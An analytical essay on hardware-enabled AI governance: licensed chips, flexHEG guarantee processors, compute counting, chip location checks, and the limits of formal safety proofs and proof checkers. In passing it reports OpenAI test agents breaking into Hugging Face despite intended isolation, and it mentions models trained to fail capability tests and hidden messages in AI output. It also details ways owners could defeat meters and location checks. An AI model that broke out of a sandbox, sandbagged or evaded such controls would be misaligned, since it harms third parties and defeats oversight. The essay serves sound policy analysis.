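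An owner who delays the replies only makes the chip's location less certain, and a regulator can then assume the chip is somewhere it isn't allowed. Unusually fast replies are a bigger problem because they can make a chip look closer than it is. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes, so methods that convert delay into distance usually assume a slower average speed, which an owner with a private fibre link could beat. Calculating the maximum distance from the speed of light in a vacuum would prevent this, but then the 10-millisecond reply would only show that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres. An owner who extracted the secret key could also have a different chip answer from the permitted location.

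| Mechanism | What it measures | What it can do | How an owner might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Work done under the current licence | Slow or stop the chip | Disable the meter or the throttle |
| Metering alone | Energy, operations or data transfers | Report signed totals | Falsify readings or split work among data centres |
| Location checks | Time taken to answer known servers | Report a region, or trigger a throttle | Use a faster link or copy the secret key |

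### What a flexHEG processor would do

A licence and a meter can enforce one or two fixed limits. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a more ambitious design that would let people change the rules after the chips were installed. David Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA commissioned a series of reports on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how engineers might build it.

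The guarantee processor could read the AI chip's memory, incoming instructions, traffic with other chips, performance counters and power use. Petrie and Aarne prefer to place it on the chip's data path, an arrangement they call an interlock, so it can monitor or block whatever goes in and out. The traffic between chips matters because only the connections show how many chips are working together, while each chip in a large training run, viewed separately, appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

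Petrie and Aarne most want to develop a method in which the developer's software declares each operation and data transfer as it happens. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations to check the declarations, which takes much less computing power than repeating them all. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a guarantee processor with 1/192 of its power could double-check one of them.

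The processor then compares the verified record with its rules. It may sign a certificate that a model took less than a stated amount of computation to train, for example, without revealing the exact figure. It may also stop the chip when the record breaks a rule. One suggested rule would require any model above a certain amount of training to include particular safety features.

A minimum number of named parties must sign any update that changes the rules. Owners might ignore an update they disliked, so the processor could stop the chip unless they installed it within, say, three months. A shorter deadline would make new rules take effect sooner but create more work for operators.

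Petrie and Aarne consider four ways to add these functions, and the faster ones are generally less secure.

| Option | What changes | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A monitoring program on the server's general-purpose processors | Fastest to deploy | The owner can run other software instead, so it can verify but not enforce |
| Firmware | Signed control software in existing components | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Usually needs the component maker's help; physical attacks can defeat the signature check |
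| Retrofit | An added or replaced part, such as the network controller | 2–4 years if integration is easy | An attacker may find it easier to separate the part from the chip |
| New silicon | A guarantee processor built into the chip or its circuit board | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier work | Slow, and the chipmaker must cooperate |

The last estimate adds the one to four years needed to change all the leading chip designs to the 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful at the frontier. Petrie and Aarne hoped to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres then planned. If chipmakers had started work when the report appeared in April 2025, new chips would not have replaced the older ones until about the end of 2028 at the earliest.

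They propose a development project costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its parts add up to 42 to 82 person-years with basic checks, and sophisticated checks would add at least 10 more. These figures exclude the work of combining the parts into a working system. They guess that developers might tolerate an extra cost for the finished product of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support.

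### Counting the operations in a training run

A full record of a large training run would be unmanageable. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each AI chip might generate 10 kilobytes of declarations per second, so 100,000 chips would generate a gigabyte per second. Some rules require much less information. Petrie and Aarne describe one such rule in detail, a limit on the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or individual additions and multiplications, in a training run.

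The difficulty is adding up work from many chips without counting any of it twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 operations between them.

Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each interlock keep a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. Each chip first switches off long enough to clear its memory, and its interlock starts a new session with the count at zero. Every message carries the sender's whole list of counts. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own list and keeps the higher count for any chip on both lists. The total is the sum of the entries.

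| Event | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| A does 500 more | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

At the end A's total is 3,500 and B's is 3,000. B's list is out of date but still correct for the data B holds, because A's last 500 operations haven't affected that data. The list would take up about 30 megabytes for a million chips, which is small compared with the gigabytes these chips normally exchange. The interlocks would also encrypt the messages so that nobody could alter the counts in transit. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between neighbouring Nvidia H100 chips would take about 3 per cent of the chips' computing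 power.

A developer could still try to hide earlier work by bringing it in from outside. For example, they could train a model up to the limit, save it, clear the chips and load it again as if it were ordinary data. The interlock would therefore record a hash of all incoming data. An auditor could inspect the data and vouch for its hash, or the system could accept only data whose hash had been public for some time.

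Petrie and Aarne give the example of a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay between runs. Reaching 10^27 operations would then require ten successive runs, which they estimate would take at least 30 months. Ten runs have only nine gaps between them, however, so the delays would add up to 27 months. These restrictions would slow a determined developer considerably but wouldn't stop one willing to wait.

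The method depends on each interlock having an accurate count of its own chip's operations. It can miss work that never leads to a message, such as failed attempts at generating training data, and it can overstate the total by including unrelated work that a chip did earlier in the same session. Even so, it is a plausible way to enforce a precise rule across a very large cluster without proving anything about the model.

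### What was in use by late 2026

Companies already sell chips with some of these functions, though mostly for other purposes. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock some of a chip's functions. Many devices also have Secure Boot, which prevents them from starting with firmware that lacks a valid signature. By April 2025 Nvidia had released an early version of "confidential computing" for its AI chips, which can produce signed evidence of which software a server has loaded. According to Petrie and Aarne, that version worked only within a single server, and Nvidia didn't claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The only flexHEG hardware they mention is a prototype that measures power use.

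The main development in 2026 was in verifying where chips are. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have found ways around the restrictions. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for strengthening enforcement. Nvidia already had a suitable tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it had introduced in December 2025 mainly to help customers manage their data centres. Customers install the software themselves, and it estimates a chip's location from operating data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Using it was voluntary at first, but Nvidia reportedly began to require it from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status.

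On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further, with a plan to require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, from the Vietnamese business news site CafeF, reports that the tool signs the measurements it sends back with a digital certificate that Nvidia builds into each data-centre GPU during manufacture. This makes it harder to pass one chip off as another.

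TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as a developer might use to train one frontier model. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has disclosed no penalties for companies that don't comply. None of these accounts describes a way to disable a chip in the wrong country. Fleet Intelligence is therefore closer to a reporting system than to the geofence in the 2023 paper, and any penalty would have to come from Nvidia or a government.

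### Different computations of the same size

Even a chip that enforced all these limits perfectly would not distinguish a safe computation from a dangerous one of the same size. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. A model with a trillion weights would reach the limit after about 17 trillion tokens.

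The formula does not depend on what the training text is about. One developer might remove every paper on making viruses more infectious, and another might deliberately include them all. If everything else were the same, the two runs would use the same routines and send the same amount of data between chips, and an interlock would count the same number of operations. Petrie and Aarne accept that the operation count is only a proxy for what a model can do.

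A dangerous computation can also be much smaller than a permitted one. Retraining a finished model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train it originally. A limit low enough to prevent that retraining would also prevent most useful AI development.

O'Gara and colleagues expect that a classifier could distinguish frontier AI training from other large computations by the number of chips, their steady heavy use and the way they communicate. But a developer could disguise this pattern by adding irrelevant calculations or splitting the work among several data centres. Petrie and Aarne add that somebody who didn't mind getting caught could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it got past the classifier. Even a classifier that correctly recognised AI training wouldn't show whether the resulting model was dangerous.

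FlexHEG could support rules that come closer to safety. A guarantee processor might permit training only on data that an auditor had approved, or test a model regularly and stop the training if it became too capable. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do badly on such tests, and they call preventing this a very difficult open problem. In both cases the chip makes only a simple comparison, of a hash with an approved list or a score with a threshold, and people have to choose the data, the test and the threshold.

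A licence leaves even more to human judgement. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test run by OpenAI, which would presumably have had a valid licence for it. Withholding tokens could have stopped the agents, but only after somebody had noticed what they were doing and decided to act.

These mechanisms could replace some of the work of inspectors and courts, because a chip can apply a limit without waiting for anyone to discover a breach. But someone would still have to decide what to allow. If a regulator mistakenly approved a dangerous training run, it would issue valid licences, and the chips would carry out the run.

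## What can be proved about an AI system

Licences and operation limits leave people to judge which AI systems are dangerous. Requiring a proof of safety would remove much of that work, because the chip would apply the same rule to every program and nobody would have to assess the developer. But somebody would first have to write a formal specification that covers the dangers people care about, and developers would then have to prove that useful AI systems meet it. By late 2026 AI had become very good at writing proofs, while writing the specification remained the harder problem.

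### Resisting attack and doing no harm

Tegmark and Omohundro would start with easy rules, such as the rule that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. This rule concerns the behaviour of a single program. If P(x) is what program P does when it receives input x, the rule has this form:

*For every input x, P(x) is a permitted behaviour.*

The proof covers every input an attacker could choose, just as the proof about the 100-cell array covered every value of x. Engineers can use the same form of proof to show that a controller never drives two motors against each other. Such proofs may take a lot of work, but they involve only things found in the program or in the description of what it is allowed to do.

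It is much harder to prove that a program will not harm anything else. An example from the online debate about the proposal involves MySQL, a widely used database program. Suppose that a server somewhere runs an old version, 5.1.32, with a flaw that nobody has discovered. Another program sends it a series of ordinary requests, all of them permitted, and the series happens to trigger the flaw and wipe the data. A rule against this would need a different form:

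*For every input x and every system S that P can reach, S still works properly after receiving P(x).*

The proof now requires an exact description of every S, including its unknown flaws. Anyone with such a description of the database could use it to find and fix the flaw. S may also be a person reading a message or a cell exposed to a protein, and neither has source code that could serve as an exact description.

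Forbidding programs to communicate at all would make most of them useless. It is better to prove that each system they communicate with resists attack. If a database came with a proof that no series of requests could damage it, nobody would need to prove that the programs using it were harmless. Tegmark and Omohundro want safety built into infrastructure as well as into AI, but then the proof about the database provides the protection, and the rule on the AI chip adds little. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they harmed a system that belonged to somebody else. Unless it cut the agents off from the network, a rule on OpenAI's chips could have prevented this only if it included an exact description of Hugging Face's computers.

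Some rules are hard to write even though everybody can recognise a violation. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about three million numbers, and a specification of "contains a dog" would have to define which combinations of those numbers count. Nobody knows how to write that down. The best available method is to train a neural network on pictures of dogs, but the resulting specification is as obscure as the systems it's supposed to check. "Do not help a terrorist make a virus" would need definitions of "help", "terrorist" and "virus", all of which seem harder to define than "dog".

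Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. Researchers have begun to work this way on ordinary programs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes using language models to develop the specification as well as the program and its proof. This could save a lot of time, but somebody still has to check that the specification matches what they intended.

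### Models that are cautious instead of exact

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against proofs about the physical world, in an essay that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to. His basic objection is that a proof concerns a model of the world and not the world itself. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that certain internal bugs would not make its software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

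Dickson also argues that the worst threats are too complex to model. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, made of about two billion atoms, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating one for a year would take roughly 10^18 times as much work, even if human cells were as simple as the one in the study. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would need more than a billion terabytes.

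The defenders of guaranteed safe AI accept that no model copies the world perfectly, but argue that a model is good enough if all its errors are on the side of caution. Let R be the set of things that can really happen and M the set of things the model allows. The model is sound if everything in R is also in M. If the model is sound and a proof shows that M contains nothing harmful, then R contains nothing harmful either, however much larger M is. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be sound without predicting the exact temperature.

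They apply this to viruses. Predicting how often an infected person will cough would require modelling the whole body. But to show that a virus can't infect anybody, they argue, it is enough to show that it can't get into a human cell. One would model whether each protein that the virus codes for could combine with any protein on the surface of human cells to let the virus in. Each calculation covers a patch of cell membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 relevant ones, that would be 90,000 calculations, which is still far less work than simulating a body.

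This cautious rule also forbids harmless things. Its defenders acknowledge that some gene therapies would fail the test because they work by getting into cells. They suggest storing antibodies against each suspicious protein and refusing to make only the proteins that no antibody works against, though they say this is not yet possible.

Their reply answers Dickson's claim that one must simulate everything, but it is less convincing as evidence that a proof could be based on the test. Each of the 90,000 calculations would have to be sound, so a program that usually predicts correctly whether two proteins bind would not be good enough. The test also covers only one way of doing harm, so a virus that killed wheat would pass it.

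Dickson complains that advocates promise certainty where engineers can offer only estimates. The defenders call this a false choice, because one can also prove an upper limit on a probability, such as a chance of at most 1 per cent that a machine overheats. This is a reasonable point about machines that fail by accident, but it helps less against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt to get a dangerous order past a check has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

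An older worry is that the laws of physics in the model might be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued that a proof of safety based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. The defenders largely concede this, and say their approach is for AI systems too capable for present safety methods but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles.

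They also think the approach works best where the science is solid and the system isn't chaotic, as in power grids and supply chains. They don't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. That limit is sensible for their purposes, but it is a serious problem for a locked chip, because general-purpose language models are the main systems the chip would have to check.

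### Whether proof is the only path

Even if a complete specification of safety is hard to write, Tegmark and Omohundro argue, relying on other evidence, such as tests, would leave a way in for an attacker. They cite the logician Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have only a finite number of states, they reason, a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a sufficiently powerful hostile AGI may well find.

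For a finite machine, a safety property that forbids certain states always has either a proof or a counterexample, and this can be shown without Gödel's theorem. We list the starting state, add every state that some input can lead to from a state on the list, and repeat until no new states appear. The process must end because a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. If the finished list contains a forbidden state, the inputs that lead to it are a counterexample; otherwise, the list is a proof that the property holds.

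A proof that checks every state of a machine can be too long to carry out. A machine with 300 bits of memory can have about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For one gigabyte of memory, the number of states has about 2.4 billion digits. Invariants and other shortcuts often give a much shorter proof, but they aren't guaranteed to, and most complexity theorists expect that some true properties have no short proof. Proof software can also fail on small circuits, as Drzevitzky's did on a 16-bit multiplier with only about 4.3 billion possible pairs of inputs.

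In practice, people who try to prove a program safe may find a proof, a counterexample, or neither, and for large programs they usually find neither. The lack of a proof does not show that a program is unsafe. An attacker also has to search, and the only successful attack may be as hard to find as a proof. The attacker's job is easier in one respect, because one flaw is enough, while a proof must rule out every flaw. This is a good reason to require proofs for systems such as the controls of a nuclear weapon.

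Even a complete search would settle only what follows from the axioms. In the lift example, the proof has to assume that the door sensor works. Without that axiom there is no proof, even if the sensor never fails. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the axioms are the right ones or that the property is the one people need. If a rule is stricter than necessary, many safe systems will have no proof that they meet it.

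Tegmark and Omohundro also make a weaker claim that holds up better. They accept that infrastructure could in theory be safe without anyone having proved it, but say that people would then have to act on beliefs and evidence that an adversary could manipulate. A proof that anyone can check is much harder to fake than a test result. This supports using proofs wherever people can write a good specification and find a proof, which is a narrower claim than that proofs are "the only path to controllable AGI".

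### From seL4 to proofs written by AI

Before language models, experts took a very long time to verify a substantial program. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system kernel kept as small as possible) whose makers produced a formal proof of its properties along with the code. Tegmark and Omohundro call the work a "gargantuan effort". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* counts it among the field's successes, but says such work hasn't spread widely because it has been highly labour-intensive and hard to automate. People can justify that much labour for a kernel that many devices share, but a locked chip would need a proof for everything anyone wanted to run on it. The 2023 proposal therefore depends on AI to write proofs quickly and in large numbers.

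*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) measured how well language models could take a formal specification and write both a program and a proof that the program meets it, a task called "vericoding". In one example, the program receives two numbers written as lists of binary digits. The specification requires it to return a valid list of binary digits whose value is the sum of the two numbers, but doesn't include a method for calculating it.

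The researchers collected 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, documentation and earlier benchmarks, and kept 10,868 after quality checks. The tasks use three languages. Dafny has a verifier that fills in much of the proof automatically. Verus does something similar for Rust, a language that programmers use for real systems. In Lean, the model has to construct more of the proof itself. Nine models usually had five attempts at each task, but ten at tasks involving long binary numbers. They saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

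| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models | At least one model, long binary numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 48.4% |
| Rust with Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% | 4.8% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 12.9% |

The third column gives the figures from the paper's summary (82, 44 and 27 per cent), but they combine the successes of all nine models. Rust is harder than Dafny partly because its numbers have a fixed size, so the proof must show that no calculation overflows. This matters for chips, where numbers also have a fixed size. Most of the tasks have solutions of under 100 lines, and Bursuc and colleagues found that longer solutions were more often wrong.

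They also repeated an older test, DafnyBench, in which the model must restore missing hints in a finished program so that the verifier accepts it. The best score was 68 per cent in June 2024, and by 2025 a single model reached 89 per cent. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that the higher score shows models had become much better at local repairs, but that the test doesn't measure whether they can write a verified program or fix a bad specification.

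In August 2025 a leading system had solved just over half of PutnamBench, a collection of problems based on a university mathematics competition. Within a year, a system called EasyProver had proved 669 of the 672 problems, along with all six from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without any extra training. An agent working on a proof can start other agents to try different strategies or prove intermediate facts, and those agents can start more. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

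EasyProver also proved or disproved every statement in the 189 tasks of VERINA, a set of small programming problems. The nine models in the vericoding study had together solved about a quarter of the same set in Lean, but they also had to write the programs, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test because the existing ones had become too easy. An AI agent wrote Rust solutions to programming-competition problems, and software translated each solution into Lean. Another agent then wrote statements about the translated program, for example that it always returns the right answer or never overflows. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each statement and proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 (52.7 per cent). This figure may understate EasyProver's ability, because the collection deliberately includes some false statements.

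These results largely confirm the prediction that AI would take over the search for proofs. But the programs in these tests are still much simpler than the software in a data centre. Those in the harder test are single functions that take some data and return an answer. Ganguly and colleagues excluded programs that keep a changing internal state, as well as common features such as hash tables, because their tools couldn't handle them.

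### Proofs that establish too little

A verifier can accept a program that does the wrong thing. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification says only that the result must not be negative. A program that always returns 0 provably meets this specification, but it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

This example comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often similar cases occur. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to write verified programs for 164 simple tasks, ten times each, using a method from earlier research. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. However, 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that states what must be true when the program finishes. Dafny had checked that these programs were well formed and would terminate, among other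 things, but not that they gave the right answer. Only 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. Some of the remaining 3.4 per cent may have had a meaningful condition written directly into the program.

Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results more than the method, because the method's prompt never asked for postconditions. They then tested their own system, which rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11 and 15 per cent of the programs that passed still failed hidden tests. Most of these programs probably failed because their specifications didn't capture the task, although an error in the translation to Rust could also cause a failure.

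The vericoding study had a similar problem, even though people had prepared its specifications with some care. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent badly translated from another language. They also had to block tricks such as replacing the required condition with one that is always true.

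*VeriContest* (2026) measured the skills separately on 1,006 competition problems in Rust. The strongest of ten models wrote correct code from an English description for 97.5 per cent of the problems, but correct specifications for only 57.2 per cent. It produced correct proofs for 13.8 per cent and completed the whole process for 6.8 per cent. A system like EasyProver might do much better on the proofs. Searching harder doesn't help in the same way with specifications, because there is no way to check that a specification matches what somebody meant as reliably as a proof checker can check a proof.

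A locked chip would avoid some of these failures. It would compute the statement to prove from its own built-in rule, so a developer couldn't get a program accepted by leaving out the postcondition. But if the built-in rule were too weak, every chip would accept the same bad programs. Competition problems come with tests that may expose such a mistake, but a rule about preventing a catastrophe has no comparable tests.

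### Getting verified code out of a neural network

All these results concern ordinary programs, while the systems people most want to restrain are neural networks. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. He adds that computers calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, 10^16 + 1 rounds to 10^16, so (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A proof that treats the weights as exact real numbers may therefore not apply to the calculation the chip performs.

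Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by replacing the network with verified code. They suggest that a language model could write this code directly, or that researchers could extract it from a trained network using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

Writing code directly has advanced quickly, as the vericoding results show, but it needs a specification. It therefore suits tasks that are easy to specify, such as sorting a list. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves say that machine learning outperforms anything people know how to program at translation, image generation and conversation. Nobody can write a complete specification for these tasks. One could still try to prove something narrower about a program that does them, for example that it never sends data to another computer, but this would not show whether its answers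 were dangerous.

Extraction is important to the plan because a network could in principle contain a good method that nobody has specified, but the evidence that extraction works is limited. Tegmark's demonstration recovered a program for adding binary numbers. The 2023 paper lists automating such work as an open problem and proposes building a collection of networks trained on known algorithms so that researchers can measure their progress. It suggests starting with a network that has learned to sort. Sorting and addition have short, exact algorithms, but much of what a large language model has learned may have no description much shorter than its weights. In that case, the extracted program would be as hard to verify as the network.

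Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that a model may need to be an AGI before it can explain its own knowledge as code, and by then it might be too late. They hope to avoid this by having a separate AI study the network from outside.

### A strict rule or a weak one

An early objection to the 2023 paper was that its plan seems to prevent its own first step, training a neural network. Developers need a trained network before they can extract verified code from it, and training requires running the network repeatedly before there is any proof about it. If powerful chips run only proven programs, developers cannot use them to train networks, or even to run a rejected network to find out why the proof failed.

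Under a strict rule, a chip would run an AI model only with a proof that the model can't help cause certain catastrophes. No current frontier model has such a proof, and nobody knows how to specify the property, let alone prove it, so the chip would run none of them. If such chips replaced all others, the rule would amount to a ban on current frontier AI, whether or not a given model was dangerous. Some people would welcome that, but a much simpler chip could enforce a ban without checking proofs, and getting governments and companies to accept it would be just as hard politically.

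A rule weak enough for present models to pass might require proofs that the software stays within its own memory, finishes each calculation and uses only the processors assigned to it. Developers could probably prove these things about the routines that run a neural network, and doing so would prevent some hacking of the data centre. But the same proofs would hold for any weights, so the chip would still run unverified AI, including a model trained to design viruses.

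Tegmark and Omohundro's specifications would become stricter as the risk grew, so one could start with the weak rule. This helps only if some specification between the weakest and the strictest is useful. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes one possibility, in which an unverified network controls a system such as a power grid but verified software can take over. Before each step, the software checks whether a simple backup controller could still return the grid to safety afterward. If not, the backup takes over. The proof covers the check, the backup and a model of the grid, and it doesn't depend on how the network works.

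This is a good way to use a network that nobody understands. But to enforce it, the chip would have to ensure that the network's output reached the grid only through the verified software. That is feasible in a dedicated control system. In a data centre, though, the output might be text on somebody's screen, and a backup controller cannot override a person who has read instructions for making a virus.

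The defenders also suggest accepting a dangerous AI's answer only if it comes with proof that it is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, with no choice of wording in which to hide a message. For example, the only prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633 are 89 and 97. But a request for a letter or a computer program has countless acceptable answers, so the method would exclude most of what people now use AI for.

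The remaining option is to exempt training. Chips in a sealed building might be allowed to run unproven networks if only finished programs with proofs could leave. The most important proof would then be about the building, including its network connections and staff. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated in July 2026. Somebody would have to decide which developers got the exemption and inspect how they used it, and the chips in such a building would check a licence instead of a proof.

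## Who verifies the verifiers

A chip that requires proofs is only as reliable as its proof checker. If the checker accepts a bad proof for a dangerous program, the chip will run it. To prevent this, Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". People would also keep control of the specification.

The 300-line Metamath checker can check any proof from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and a programmer could read all of it in an afternoon. But trusting its results requires trusting much more than those 300 lines.

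### What the checker relies on

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For the Metamath checker, it includes the Python interpreter, which has several hundred thousand lines of C, and the compiler that built it. It also includes an operating system, often with tens of millions of lines, and a processor. An error in any of these could make the checker accept a bad proof, even if the checker's own 300 lines contain no mistake.

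A chipmaker could avoid much of this by writing the checker in machine code or building it as a circuit. The checker could then do without Python and the operating system, but several other parts would remain.

| Part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Axioms and rules of inference | They contradict each other, so every statement has a proof |
| Description of the chip's instructions | The real chip behaves differently from the one in the proof |
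| Procedure that turns a program into a statement to prove | It omits a condition, so a valid proof establishes too little |
| Checker | It accepts an invalid step |
| Compiler, if there is one | It produces a checker that differs from the source code |
| Processor | It carries out an instruction wrongly, because of a design error or a fault introduced in manufacture |
| Written rule | It differs from the rule people meant |

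The axioms need careful review as well as the 300-line checker. A Metamath file lists its own axioms, and the checker accepts them all. If a chip did the same, a developer could list "this program is safe" as an axiom and prove it in one step, so the chip would need a fixed list. Metamath also treats every definition as an axiom, and the basic checker doesn't test whether a new definition is a harmless abbreviation. For proofs about programs, the list would have to describe each instruction a program can use. On a modern GPU, that description would probably be far longer than the checker.

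Bugs do occur in the parts surrounding proven code. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved its properties in Lean. *Who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, describes a search for bugs that found none in the proven code but two outside it. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which the specification had not ruled out. The other was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ software on which compiled Lean programs depend.

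### Errors in working checkers

Metamath's checker is unusually small. Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean have richer languages, in which people write programs as well as proofs. In both, a component called the kernel checks every finished proof, so mistakes in most of the other software won't cause it to accept an invalid proof.

A soundness bug is an error that lets somebody prove a false statement. The worst kind lets them prove False, a statement that is false by definition. Any statement follows from False, so anyone with such a proof can add a line and prove whatever they like. On locked chips, the same few lines could certify any program on every chip with the same checker.

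Rocq's developers, who called it Coq until 2025, keep a public list of critical errors. The edition released with version 8.20, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, covers about twenty years and describes 49 fixed errors and 6 unfixed ones. Some of these only crash the program or hide that a user has switched off a safety check. The list doesn't include a count of those that lead to a proof of False, but many entries point to a working exploit, and a few of the errors had gone unnoticed for years.

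| Error in Rocq | How long it lasted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel omitted some conditions on the levels of types | May 2006 to August 2019 | Developers wrote exploits for versions 8.4 to 8.9 |
| A library of sets conflicted with the kernel's rule for recursive functions | Version 6.1 to October 2014 | The library was inconsistent from the start |
| The virtual machine confused values in types with more than 256 basic values | Version 8.1 to 2015 | The kernel could treat different values as equal |
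| The translation of names into another language gave two names the same form | Version 8.5 to May 2016 | The kernel could treat True and False as the same |

The "levels" in the table are numbers Rocq assigns to types so that no type can contain itself. Allowing that would lead to a contradiction, as with the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. If the kernel misses a condition on the levels, the contradiction returns.

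The developers rate many of the errors as unlikely to arise by chance. That reassures mathematicians who make honest mistakes, but a locked chip would face people looking for such errors on purpose, and there are still some to find. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes a flaw in the check that recursive functions finish, and lists every version before 9.2.0 as affected. The check matters because a function that calls itself forever can appear to return a proof of anything. Version 9.2.0 still contained a related flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) made public in August, as well as the flaw in OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*. The latter involved the check on levels, which Rocq lets users switch off inside one module. After the module ended, Rocq reported that the check was on again when it was still off, which was enough to prove False.

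Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. For Lean 4, the developers added features to the kernel, mainly for speed, and these introduced some soundness bugs. People found several more within weeks in the summer of 2026. On 22 July Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Another fix followed on 28 July. The notes for version 4.33.0, which Lean (2026) released on 10 August, list twelve kernel changes and describe five of them, including the two July fixes, as corrections of definite soundness problems.

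Three of the five flaws matter less for a locked chip. To exploit Hulin's, for example, an attacker must run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest, comparator, works on an exported copy of the proof, so those three didn't affect it, but the other two did. A chip would presumably also receive a finished proof from an untrusted source.

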